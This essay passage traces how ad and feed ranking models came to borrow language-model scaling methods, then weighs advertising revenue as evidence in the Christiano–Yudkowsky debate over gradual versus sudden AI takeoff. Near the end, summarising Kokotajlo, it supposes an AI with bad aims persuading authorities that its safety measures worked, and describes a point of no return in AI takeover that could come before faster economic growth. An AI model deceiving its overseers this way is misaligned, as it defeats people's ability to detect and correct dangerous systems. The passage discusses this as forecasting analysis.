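Click models and language models both have an error floor. The standard formula for language models includes one because nobody can predict exactly what a stranger will write next. The more important difference is that a lower error in a click model brings slightly better ads, while a language model that predicts text better can also become able to translate, answer questions or write working programs without separate training for each task.

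Zhai, Liao and colleagues at Meta showed in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024) that the plateau had come from the old design, not from the click data. Building on the success of transformers in language and vision, they replaced the model's thousands of hand-built features with each person's history, written as a sequence of items and actions, such as "marathon video, watched to the end; opera video, skipped; shoe ad, clicked". The model predicts what comes next in the sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word.

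At low levels of computation, the older models could still win, thanks to the features that engineers had built by hand. They stopped improving at about 200 billion parameters. The new ones kept improving up to 1.5 trillion, and a year of training took nearly as much computation as GPT-3. Their error in ranking followed the curve:

error = 0.549 − 0.0053 ln C

where C is the computation spent on training per day. Ten times the computation lowers the error by about 0.012. According to Zhai and colleagues, a drop of 0.001 usually raises a product's main metrics by about half a percent, so such a gain is worth having.

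Lack of data was not the obstacle either. Users of a large platform take a few orders of magnitude more actions in a day than the number of words GPT-3 processed in all its training. Ad companies had more data than the language laboratories, and for a long time more computation too, but they still ended up borrowing the method that made use of both.

### Language-model methods return to advertising

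In a live test, the new model raised the main engagement metric by 12.4 percent and a consumption metric by 4.4 percent. These are very large gains for a ranking system that hundreds of people had been improving for years.

Zhai and colleagues attributed part of the gain to a special variant of the transformer, but that part is less certain. *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (2025) compared the variant with a standard transformer in another company's setting and found no clear advantage, although the variant had about 1.5 times as many parameters. If that finding holds, recommenders mostly needed what language researchers had already published. The same paper also adopted the language researchers' training method. Pretraining on general behavior and then fine-tuning on the ranking task improved ranking by 2.32 percent, compared with 1.17 percent for a full year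 of fine-tuning alone.

Meta then applied the approach to ads with GEM, its Generative Ads Recommendation Model, which Meta (2025) described as the industry's largest foundation model for recommendation. GEM is too slow to choose ads itself, so Meta uses it to train hundreds of smaller models that do. These learn to imitate GEM's predictions and reuse some of what it has learned about users.

| Change at Meta | Reported gain |
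|---|---|
| Generative recommender (2024) | 12.4% in the main engagement metric |
| GEM, second quarter of 2025 | 5% in ad conversions on Instagram, 3% on Facebook's feed |
| Models of user histories, with other changes (August 2026) | 6% in conversions on Instagram, 3% on Facebook, 3.5% in Facebook ad clicks |

The last row comes from an engineering post by Meta (2026), which reports cumulative gains, so they may include some of GEM's. All of these figures are Meta's own.

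Advertising models now borrow directly from general AI. To process long histories with less compute, Xiong and colleagues used a form of attention that DeepSeek had invented for its language models. They also found that their ad model gained much more from extra size when they described each item with a general model's embeddings of its content than when they used arbitrary IDs alone. What general models had learned from text and images was therefore improving ad models, while ad models contributed nothing comparable in return.

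Hardware and software carry over less easily. GEM's training computation quadrupled in the year to August 2026, but Meta (2026) reported that tools built for language models did not work well for it. One reason is that user histories range from hundreds of entries to tens of thousands. Standard software would pad the short ones with blanks, which could waste up to half of the computation. Meta had to write its own routines, and even then GEM used only 20 to 25 percent of its processors' theoretical capacity.

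*Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes a successor to the 2024 design. With histories of 16,384 actions, the new design predicts more accurately than the original and needs 60 percent less computation to train and 91 percent less to run. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) tested more than 40 changes to recommenders and found that the error followed a power law whether a change helped or hurt.

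Not everyone accepts that recommendation models now scale as language models do. *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026) argues that no such law exists yet for recommendation models because the raw logs of user behavior are too flawed to learn from predictably. That claim is hard to reconcile with several independent sets of scaling curves from companies that train on such logs. It is more convincing for language models adapted to recommendation, which are the paper's real subject.

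### Whether general AI would have come much later

Someone who thinks ad profits were essential can point to much more than DeepMind's losses. Google and Facebook published most of their research and gave away the software they used for it. OpenAI built GPT-3 on a design from Google, and in 2020 it adopted PyTorch, a free programming toolkit from FAIR. OpenAI might not have existed without Google's spending, because its founders wanted a counterweight to Google, which had just bought DeepMind. OpenAI also collected the training text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, an ad-funded site, and a web without advertising would probably have had much less free writing on it.

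The decisive steps, however, were cheap. Hinton's students used two gaming GPUs to train the image network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. Outside estimates put the cost of training GPT-3 in 2020 at about $5 million, about as much as Google earned from ads every 18 minutes that year. The research behind GPT-3 cost far more than the final training run, but a software company, a government or a few rich donors could have afforded such sums.

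The ad companies were also slow to spend their money on scaling up neural networks. Google had the transformer, the chips and the cash, but OpenAI built GPT-3 first. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* (September 2021), Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, listed the failure over the past decade to scale up neural networks until money became the limit as one of the ordinary mistakes that hold back any technology. If he is right, the field was short of people willing to bet on very large models, not short of money.

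How long the delay would have been depends on what we imagine removing. Suppose first that Google had the same business but no machine learning in its ads. If 20 percent of its ad revenue depended on learning, it would have lost about $27 billion in 2019. Alphabet's operating profit that year was about $34 billion, after paying for DeepMind. Even if none of its costs had fallen, Alphabet would have made about $7 billion and could have kept DeepMind. In that case general AI would have arrived at about the same time, unless the success of learned ranking convinced managers that AI research was worth funding. It may well have helped convince them, since Google and Facebook were among the few companies that had seen small improvements in prediction produce large sums of money.

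Without a large advertising business, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple would still have been rich, gamers would still have bought GPUs, and universities would still have worked on neural networks. But speech recognition and translation would have had fewer users and smaller budgets, and dozens of researchers who spent the 2010s on open-ended problems at very high salaries would have needed another source of funding. General AI would probably have been delayed by a few years. A delay of more than a decade seems hard to defend, because the main discoveries cost so little. Both estimates are guesses, because nobody can say how soon another company would have funded research like "Attention Is All You Need", the eight-author translation paper that introduced the transformer, and allowed its publication.

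## How far the evidence should move a reader toward the gradualist view

Advertising supplied few of the methods of general AI, so it is unclear whether a gradualist can count ad revenue as early value from the technology that later became general. Christiano left ad revenue out when he tried in 2023 to measure the evidence.

### What Christiano counted

In a forum post that year, Christiano proposed asking how much AI earns before it becomes powerful enough to double world output every year. Gradualists expected tens of trillions of dollars a year. People who expected a discontinuity thought it would be less, but had not said how much less. He measured earnings so far by the revenue of "general and giant deep learning systems", the class that includes large language models, and guessed that it would be about $1 billion in 2023. Machine learning in advertising had probably earned about seventy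 times as much in 2021, so his choice of category greatly affected his estimate.

Christiano granted that others might define the category differently. Later in the discussion, he said it covers systems that benefit so strongly from scale that doubling their computation more than doubles their economic value. He thought language models were much closer to meeting this criterion than earlier systems.

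Ad and feed models fall far short of Christiano's criterion, which requires a gain of more than 100 percent from a doubling of computation. On Meta's 2024 scaling curve, a doubling lowers a ranking model's error by about 0.0037, which by the engineers' rule of thumb raises a product's main metrics by a little under 2 percent. The first click models brought in a lot of money for little computation, and later ones added less and less, the opposite of the pattern Christiano had in mind.

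It is harder to say whether language models meet the criterion. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, reported in January 2026 that between 2023 and 2025 the company's computing capacity grew 9.5-fold and its annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue times twelve) grew tenfold, from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Value therefore grew roughly in proportion to computation, which is a borderline result. But this is a poor test, because a company that doubles its customers needs about twice the computation to serve them even if its model stays the same.

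There is still a case for counting ads. In an earlier forum discussion, one participant complained that recommendations felt no better than they had ten years before. Another replied that customers can't see most of what deep learning does, because companies use it inside services that get only a bit better each year. He noted that Google could justify spending $130 million on graphics processors in about 2014, long before chatbots. If he is right, a count that starts with language models leaves out most of what deep learning was worth before 2022. This is a good reason to include ads in a history of AI's economic value, but a weaker reason to include them in a forecast about general AI, since Christiano wanted a class of systems that could plausibly grow until they automate the whole economy.

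Christiano also suggested that cost might be a better measure than revenue, which can depend on unimportant facts about who owns what. Suppose Google had bought its click predictions from a separate company for $10 billion a year. That company would have reported $10 billion in AI revenue. Google made the predictions itself, so nobody reported any AI revenue, though the ads and models would have been the same. Measuring cost also avoids having to guess what Google would have earned without its models. Alphabet and Meta spent about $43 billion on buildings and equipment in 2021. If a quarter of that was for learned models, the cost was about $11 billion before salaries, which is below the lowest of the three estimates of revenue due to learning.

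### Working the calculation

To use revenue as evidence, Christiano had to decide what the discontinuity view predicted. He supposed that under that view, AI's yearly revenue just before takeoff would be between $10 million, about what ten people in a basement might earn, and $10 trillion, just short of what he expected himself. He spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each of the six tenfold steps in that range had a one-sixth chance.

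Revenue of $1 billion is two steps above $10 million. If AI has earned that much and takeoff has not begun, the first third of the range is ruled out. The discontinuity view had given only a two-thirds chance to getting this far, while gradualists had been practically certain of it. The evidence therefore favors gradualism by a factor of 1 ÷ 2/3, or 3/2. For revenue of R dollars in general:

factor = 6 / (13 − log₁₀ R)

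The 13 is there because $10 trillion is 10¹³ dollars. A reader applies the factor by multiplying it by the odds they gave gradualism beforehand. For someone who thought the two views equally likely, odds of 1 to 1 become 1.5 to 1, which is a 60 percent probability of gradualism.

The table adds the three estimates of how much ad revenue depended on machine learning in 2021.

| Revenue counted | Share of the range ruled out | Factor favoring gradualism | A 50 percent belief becomes |
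|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (general systems, 2023) | 33% | 1.5 | 60% |
| $18 billion (5% of ad revenue) | 54% | 2.2 | 69% |
| $71 billion (20% of ad revenue) | 64% | 2.8 | 74% |
| $178 billion (50% of ad revenue) | 71% | 3.4 | 77% |

Varying machine learning's share from 5 to 50 percent changes the factor only from 2.2 to 3.4. Within the more plausible range of $60 to $130 billion, the factor stays between 2.7 and 3.2. Whether to count ads at all matters more, since including them raises the factor from 1.5 to 2.8 on the middle estimate. The result therefore depends less on estimates of counterfactual revenue than on this choice of category, which experiments on feeds can't settle.

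A reader also can't multiply the factors together, because counting $71 billion from ads already rules out every level below that. Another $1 billion earned by language models then adds almost no evidence.

The ends of the range are somewhat arbitrary. Christiano was willing to raise the top to $100 trillion, which lowers the factor for $71 billion from 2.8 to 2.2. If the range keeps its original top but starts at $1 billion, on the grounds that nobody sensible expected AI to earn less, the factor is 1.9.

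Under this method, each increase in AI's revenue slightly favors gradualism, but the arrival of transformative AI while revenue was small would almost refute it. This can make it seem that evidence could only ever favor gradualism. Christiano accepted the asymmetry and compared it to two people predicting when the world will end. Alice says it will end at noon, and Bob says it could end at any moment before noon. Each minute that passes without the world ending is slight evidence against Bob. This is fair to him, because Alice would be wrong if the world ended at ten.

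### The replies

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, rejected the even spread. He did not think language models were an early form of general AI, so to him Christiano was asking how much some other kind of software would earn. That question had nothing to do with Byrnes's belief in a sudden takeoff. He wrote that the law of conservation of energy makes no prediction about how long tritium takes to decay. It would be silly to say that the law "predicts" a half-life spread evenly on a log scale from a femtosecond to the age of the universe, and then to lower the law's score once the half-life is known.

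Christiano answered that a claim about takeoff can't be neutral in this way. If software that is not general AI transforms the world before general AI arrives, then takeoff was gradual, whatever one calls the software. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff must therefore believe that other AI will stay below some level of impact. Christiano accepted that Byrnes might see nearly all the drop in probability as falling between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, in which case smaller sums would not be evidence for either view. But he wanted to know what principle would allow $1 trillion and rule out $10 trillion.

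Byrnes suggested that such AI might level off at about the importance of the internet or the car. He also thought anyone could have foreseen the early part of the range, in which AI earns $1 billion a year, because translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry and tourists had been using Babel Fish, a poor but free translator, since the 1990s. To him, the controversial part of gradualism was its prediction that AI would earn $100 trillion, and he saw no reason to give a theory credit for its obvious predictions.

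This objection is even stronger against using advertising as evidence. By 2010, few people who knew how Google made its money could have doubted that ranking ads was worth billions. An outcome that rival views also predicted adds little support for the gradualist view. Christiano replied that it had not been obvious that a network trained to imitate people could handle customer support, write marketing copy or help programmers. That is a fair point about language models, but it doesn't apply to click models, which did what their designers built them to do.

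Byrnes then separated what a system can do from what it earns. He agreed that anyone whom language models had surprised should change their mind about them, but he didn't see what the $1 billion added after that, and was mostly surprised that it was so low. Christiano replied that revenue was a reasonable indicator of how general the automation had become. This makes sense for a chatbot with many uses, because more revenue probably means it does more kinds of work, but not for an ad ranker, which may earn twice as much simply because it has twice as many advertisers.

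Another participant defended Yudkowsky on different grounds. Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak kind of thinking, which can be useful but never grows into general intelligence, from a strong kind, which can. The participant argued that revenue does not test this distinction, and that one would have to look for signs of strong thinking in a system's output. Someone who found none would have no reason to give up the distinction, however much the system earned. On this view, the ad business is a clear example of valuable weak thinking, and its revenue should raise only the estimate of what narrow systems can earn.

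The same participant accepted that the rise of language models favored gradualism by a factor of about four. He asked why Yudkowsky should say much about that, since someone who was nearly certain before would still be nearly certain after. Christiano replied that a factor of two is about as much as people normally get when comparing serious views on a messy subject. Ten such factors would take a person from 99.9 percent confidence to 50 percent, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000, so "you can't just go around ignoring a couple of them every few years". He also found the division vague and asked for a description of the tasks that a scaled-up language model could not do.

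I would side with Christiano on language models, where people have had to move the division back as the models learned to do more. Click models haven't required this, because nobody thought they were a step toward strong thinking.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who took part in the discussion, pointed out that the calculation counts against people who thought general AI might arrive by the time AI earned $1 billion. It therefore favors everyone who thought general AI would not arrive by then, including people who think it is impossible. The two-way comparison hides this wider support. Bresnahan's expectation that AI will spread slowly fits a large ad industry at least as well as gradualism does.

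Suppose a reader begins with a one-third chance for each of three views: gradual takeoff (Christiano), sudden takeoff (Yudkowsky), and no takeoff because AI is an ordinary technology (Bresnahan). Counting $71 billion from ads makes sudden takeoff 2.8 times less likely relative to each of the other views. Its probability falls to about 15 percent, while gradual takeoff and ordinary technology each rise to about 42 percent. This evidence doesn't help the reader choose between those two.

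### Evidence that everyone already had

Christiano published his prediction about takeoff in February 2018. Google, Facebook and Amazon had together earned roughly $140 billion from ads in 2017. If 20 percent of that depended on machine learning, the machine learning share was $28 billion, enough for a factor of about 2.3 in favor of the gradualist view. Growth up to 2021 raised the factor to 2.8. Only that growth came after the forecast, and it accounts for a factor of 2.8 ÷ 2.3, or about 1.2. The growth was also easy to predict by extending the earlier trend.

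Old facts can support a theory. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years when Einstein explained it in 1915, and they rightly counted the explanation in his favor. His equations gave the exact size of the effect and left him no room to adjust it, whereas gradualism doesn't predict any particular figure for ad revenue. If the industry had been a tenth as large, gradualists could have called it an early stage and kept their view.

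A reader could also count the same fact twice. When Christiano gave gradual takeoff a 70 percent chance, he knew that Google was rich and roughly why. Yudkowsky knew this too, and had watched the industry grow for more than a decade by the time he and Christiano went through the 2018 essay together in September 2021. A reader who starts from Christiano's 70 percent and then applies the factor of 2.8 for advertising is probably counting evidence that the 70 percent already includes. The factor is for people who formed their opinion without considering the industry.

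Even they should use a smaller one, because ad models may not belong in the category. If they don't, the two views expected the same revenue from them and the factor is 1. Suppose the reader gives a one-in-four chance that ad models do belong. On the middle estimate, someone who holds the discontinuity view would have expected revenue this high with probability:

0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.84

Here $71 billion leaves 0.36 of the range open. If there is a one in four chance that ad models count, the factor is 1 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.2, which raises a 50 percent belief in gradualism to 54 percent. That chance seems generous given how badly ad models fail Christiano's own criterion. At one in ten, the belief rises to only 52 percent. Advertising before 2022 should therefore move an undecided reader toward gradualism by a few percentage points at most.

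### A forecast about where profits would come from

Gradualists made predictions that could have failed. In 2021, while trying to get Yudkowsky to bet on ordinary events before takeoff, Christiano predicted that almost all AI profits would come from areas that had made "almost-as-much profit in recent years".

Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't be especially surprised if machine translation, or chatbots that play a romantic partner, suddenly became much better. He was interested in jumps in ability and didn't much care whether profits jumped too. Christiano then guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and would grow closer to twofold than tenfold each year. Yudkowsky offered no competing figure for translation, so he would get little credit if Christiano turned out to be wrong.

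The forecast held up well for advertising. Google and Meta were making large profits from ads in 2021 and continued to as their models improved.

The forecast did badly for the companies that sell general models. In 2021 hardly anyone was paying for generated text. OpenAI's annualized revenue then went from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Anthropic's had reached $3 billion by the middle of 2025, according to a news report by Tong and Dastin listed in Gwern Branwen's *‘AI economics’ directory*. The company reported annualized revenue of $14 billion in February 2026 and more than $30 billion that April. Both companies were still losing money in 2025, so these revenue figures don't strictly test a forecast about profits. But when an area's revenue triples or grows tenfold in a year, its revenue the year before was not almost as large.

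The new profits went mostly to Nvidia, which sold the chips. It earned $4.4 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, $29.8 billion in the next, and about $120 billion in the year that ended in January 2026. AI chips were already an established business in 2021, so in a sense Christiano had the right area. But Nvidia's profit rose almost sevenfold in a single year, to about three times its previous best, which is hard to reconcile with "almost as much".

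Two of his other expectations were more accurate. In the same 2021 exchange, he said the really crazy outcome would be for somebody to spend $1 billion and then earn $100 billion a year. Nothing like that happened. OpenAI had raised more than $10 billion by the time it was earning $2 billion a year. In the 2023 post, he wrote that general systems were on track to reach $10 billion in two or three years, if not sooner, and they did.

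Revenue grew much faster than Christiano expected in 2021, but it still passed through every stage from $1 billion to beyond $10 billion, in view of the public and investors. This is better evidence for gradualism than anything in the history of advertising, because the systems are the kind the gradualist view is about and Christiano made the 2023 forecast before the outcome was known.

### How forum writers reassessed the debate in 2025 and 2026

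One way to update the calculation is to use a forum writer's estimate that AI companies' revenue in 2026 is about 0.4 percent of American GDP, or roughly $125 billion a year. This gives a factor of 3.2, up from 1.5 in 2023, without counting any ad revenue. Adding $71 billion for ads would raise it only to 3.5, so the dispute over whether ad models belong in the count, which mattered a good deal in 2023, now hardly matters.

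The writer was answering someone who found AI's effect on the economy surprisingly small given what the models could do. A 2025 post had made the same complaint, arguing that people in 2021 would have been astonished to hear that anyone could soon use a model good enough to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students, while the economy carried on much as before. Investment had grown enormously, but mostly in expectation of future revenue. According to the post, this should surprise Christiano more than Yudkowsky.

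One of the few questions on which Yudkowsky and Christiano had given conflicting odds was whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. In 2021 Yudkowsky put the chance at 16 percent or more. Christiano first said less than 4 percent, then 8 percent after looking at old problems. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Christiano had written that losing on this question might move him from a 30 percent chance of a sudden takeoff to 50 percent. That would change the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, a factor of about 2.3 against gradualism.

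The growth in general systems' revenue from $1 billion to $125 billion contributes a factor of 3.2 ÷ 1.5, or 2.1, in the other direction, so the two factors nearly cancel. This arithmetic is rough because the same improvement in the models lies behind both, but it explains how informed people could each see the same five years as support for their own view.

The writer who gave the 0.4 percent figure thought events were closer to Christiano's picture than to Yudkowsky's. He thought someone with Yudkowsky's view would have expected much less revenue at this stage, and someone with Christiano's view perhaps somewhat more. Christiano, he said, seemed to have expected AI to earn over $10 trillion a year before it could easily take over the world. The writer now considered that unlikely, though he still expected more than $1 trillion and thought $10 trillion was plausible. If revenue of $125 billion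 a year tripled annually, it would pass $1 trillion in about two years and $10 trillion in about four. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether AI will be able to take over easily before those four years have passed.

Another writer was willing to bet at two to one against Christiano's main prediction, that world output would double over four years before it doubled over one. He admitted that progress had been a little smoother than he expected. But in his view the discontinuity was always supposed to begin when AI could do AI research by itself, so smooth progress before that point proved nothing. His opponent could not imagine a magical threshold between automating 99.99 percent of his own work and automating all of it, and put the current figure nearer to 20 percent than to 1 percent. Both can be right about the present, because a future threshold would not show up in revenue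 from the years before it. This makes that version of the discontinuity view hard to test and irritating to gradualists.

Short timelines also count against Christiano's prediction. In an earlier discussion, a writer worked out that if human-level AI arrived in 2030, the prediction would require world output to double between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028, then double again during 2029. Output grew by about 3 percent in 2025 and was on course for similar growth in 2026, so it would have to grow by about 37 percent in both 2027 and 2028 to complete the first doubling on time. The writer understood Christiano to agree that general AI within ten years would probably mean a fast takeoff. If so, a reader who expects general AI soon has a reason to doubt gradualism that outweighs all the advertising evidence.

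### Whether output is the right thing to measure

Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that world output is a poor guide to takeoff, even if it is forecast well. He cared about the "point of no return", after which people can no longer do much to reduce the danger from AI. Output grows faster once AI has certain abilities and companies have had time to use them. The point of no return may require different abilities and a different amount of time, so he saw no reason to expect it to coincide with faster growth.

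He gave several ways the danger could come first. Speeding up the whole economy means replacing a great deal of human work, so the AI has to be cheaper than people, and somebody has to build factories and overcome established firms. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run could replace hardly anyone, but a political faction might still pay for its advice. An AI with bad aims might not need to seize anything if it could persuade the authorities that its safety measures had worked and that the people asking for more were paranoid. Governments might also keep their best systems for themselves, so that the most important AI never appeared in anyone's sales.

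Kokotajlo's historical example was European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and it would have been very hard for anyone else to reverse this. World output was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth did not speed up much until about 1850. Kokotajlo warned against relying on the analogy, and said only that a point of no return could come before, after or at the same time as faster growth.

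He proposed judging takeoff by conditions that affect whether people can respond: whether small failures come before catastrophic ones, how much the leading AI systems differ, how worried people are, how many projects are close to the lead, and how strange the world has become. These conditions need not track economic growth. In one of his scenarios, companies invent profitable AI years before they can deploy it widely, and annual output growth then jumps from 3 percent to 300 percent without a period at around 30 percent. That would fail Christiano's test, even though everyone would have seen the change coming for years.

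By these standards, the ad industry's revenue matters less than how people reacted to its systems. Feeds that spread hostile political posts were a small failure of the kind Kokotajlo had in mind, in which a company trained a model on a measurable goal and got a result it hadn't wanted. In one of his scenarios, AI persuasion tools damage the public's ability to reason, and ad and feed ranking are much closer to that danger than to self-improving AI. But most people using a feed did not think of it as AI, so they could easily miss any warning in its failures.
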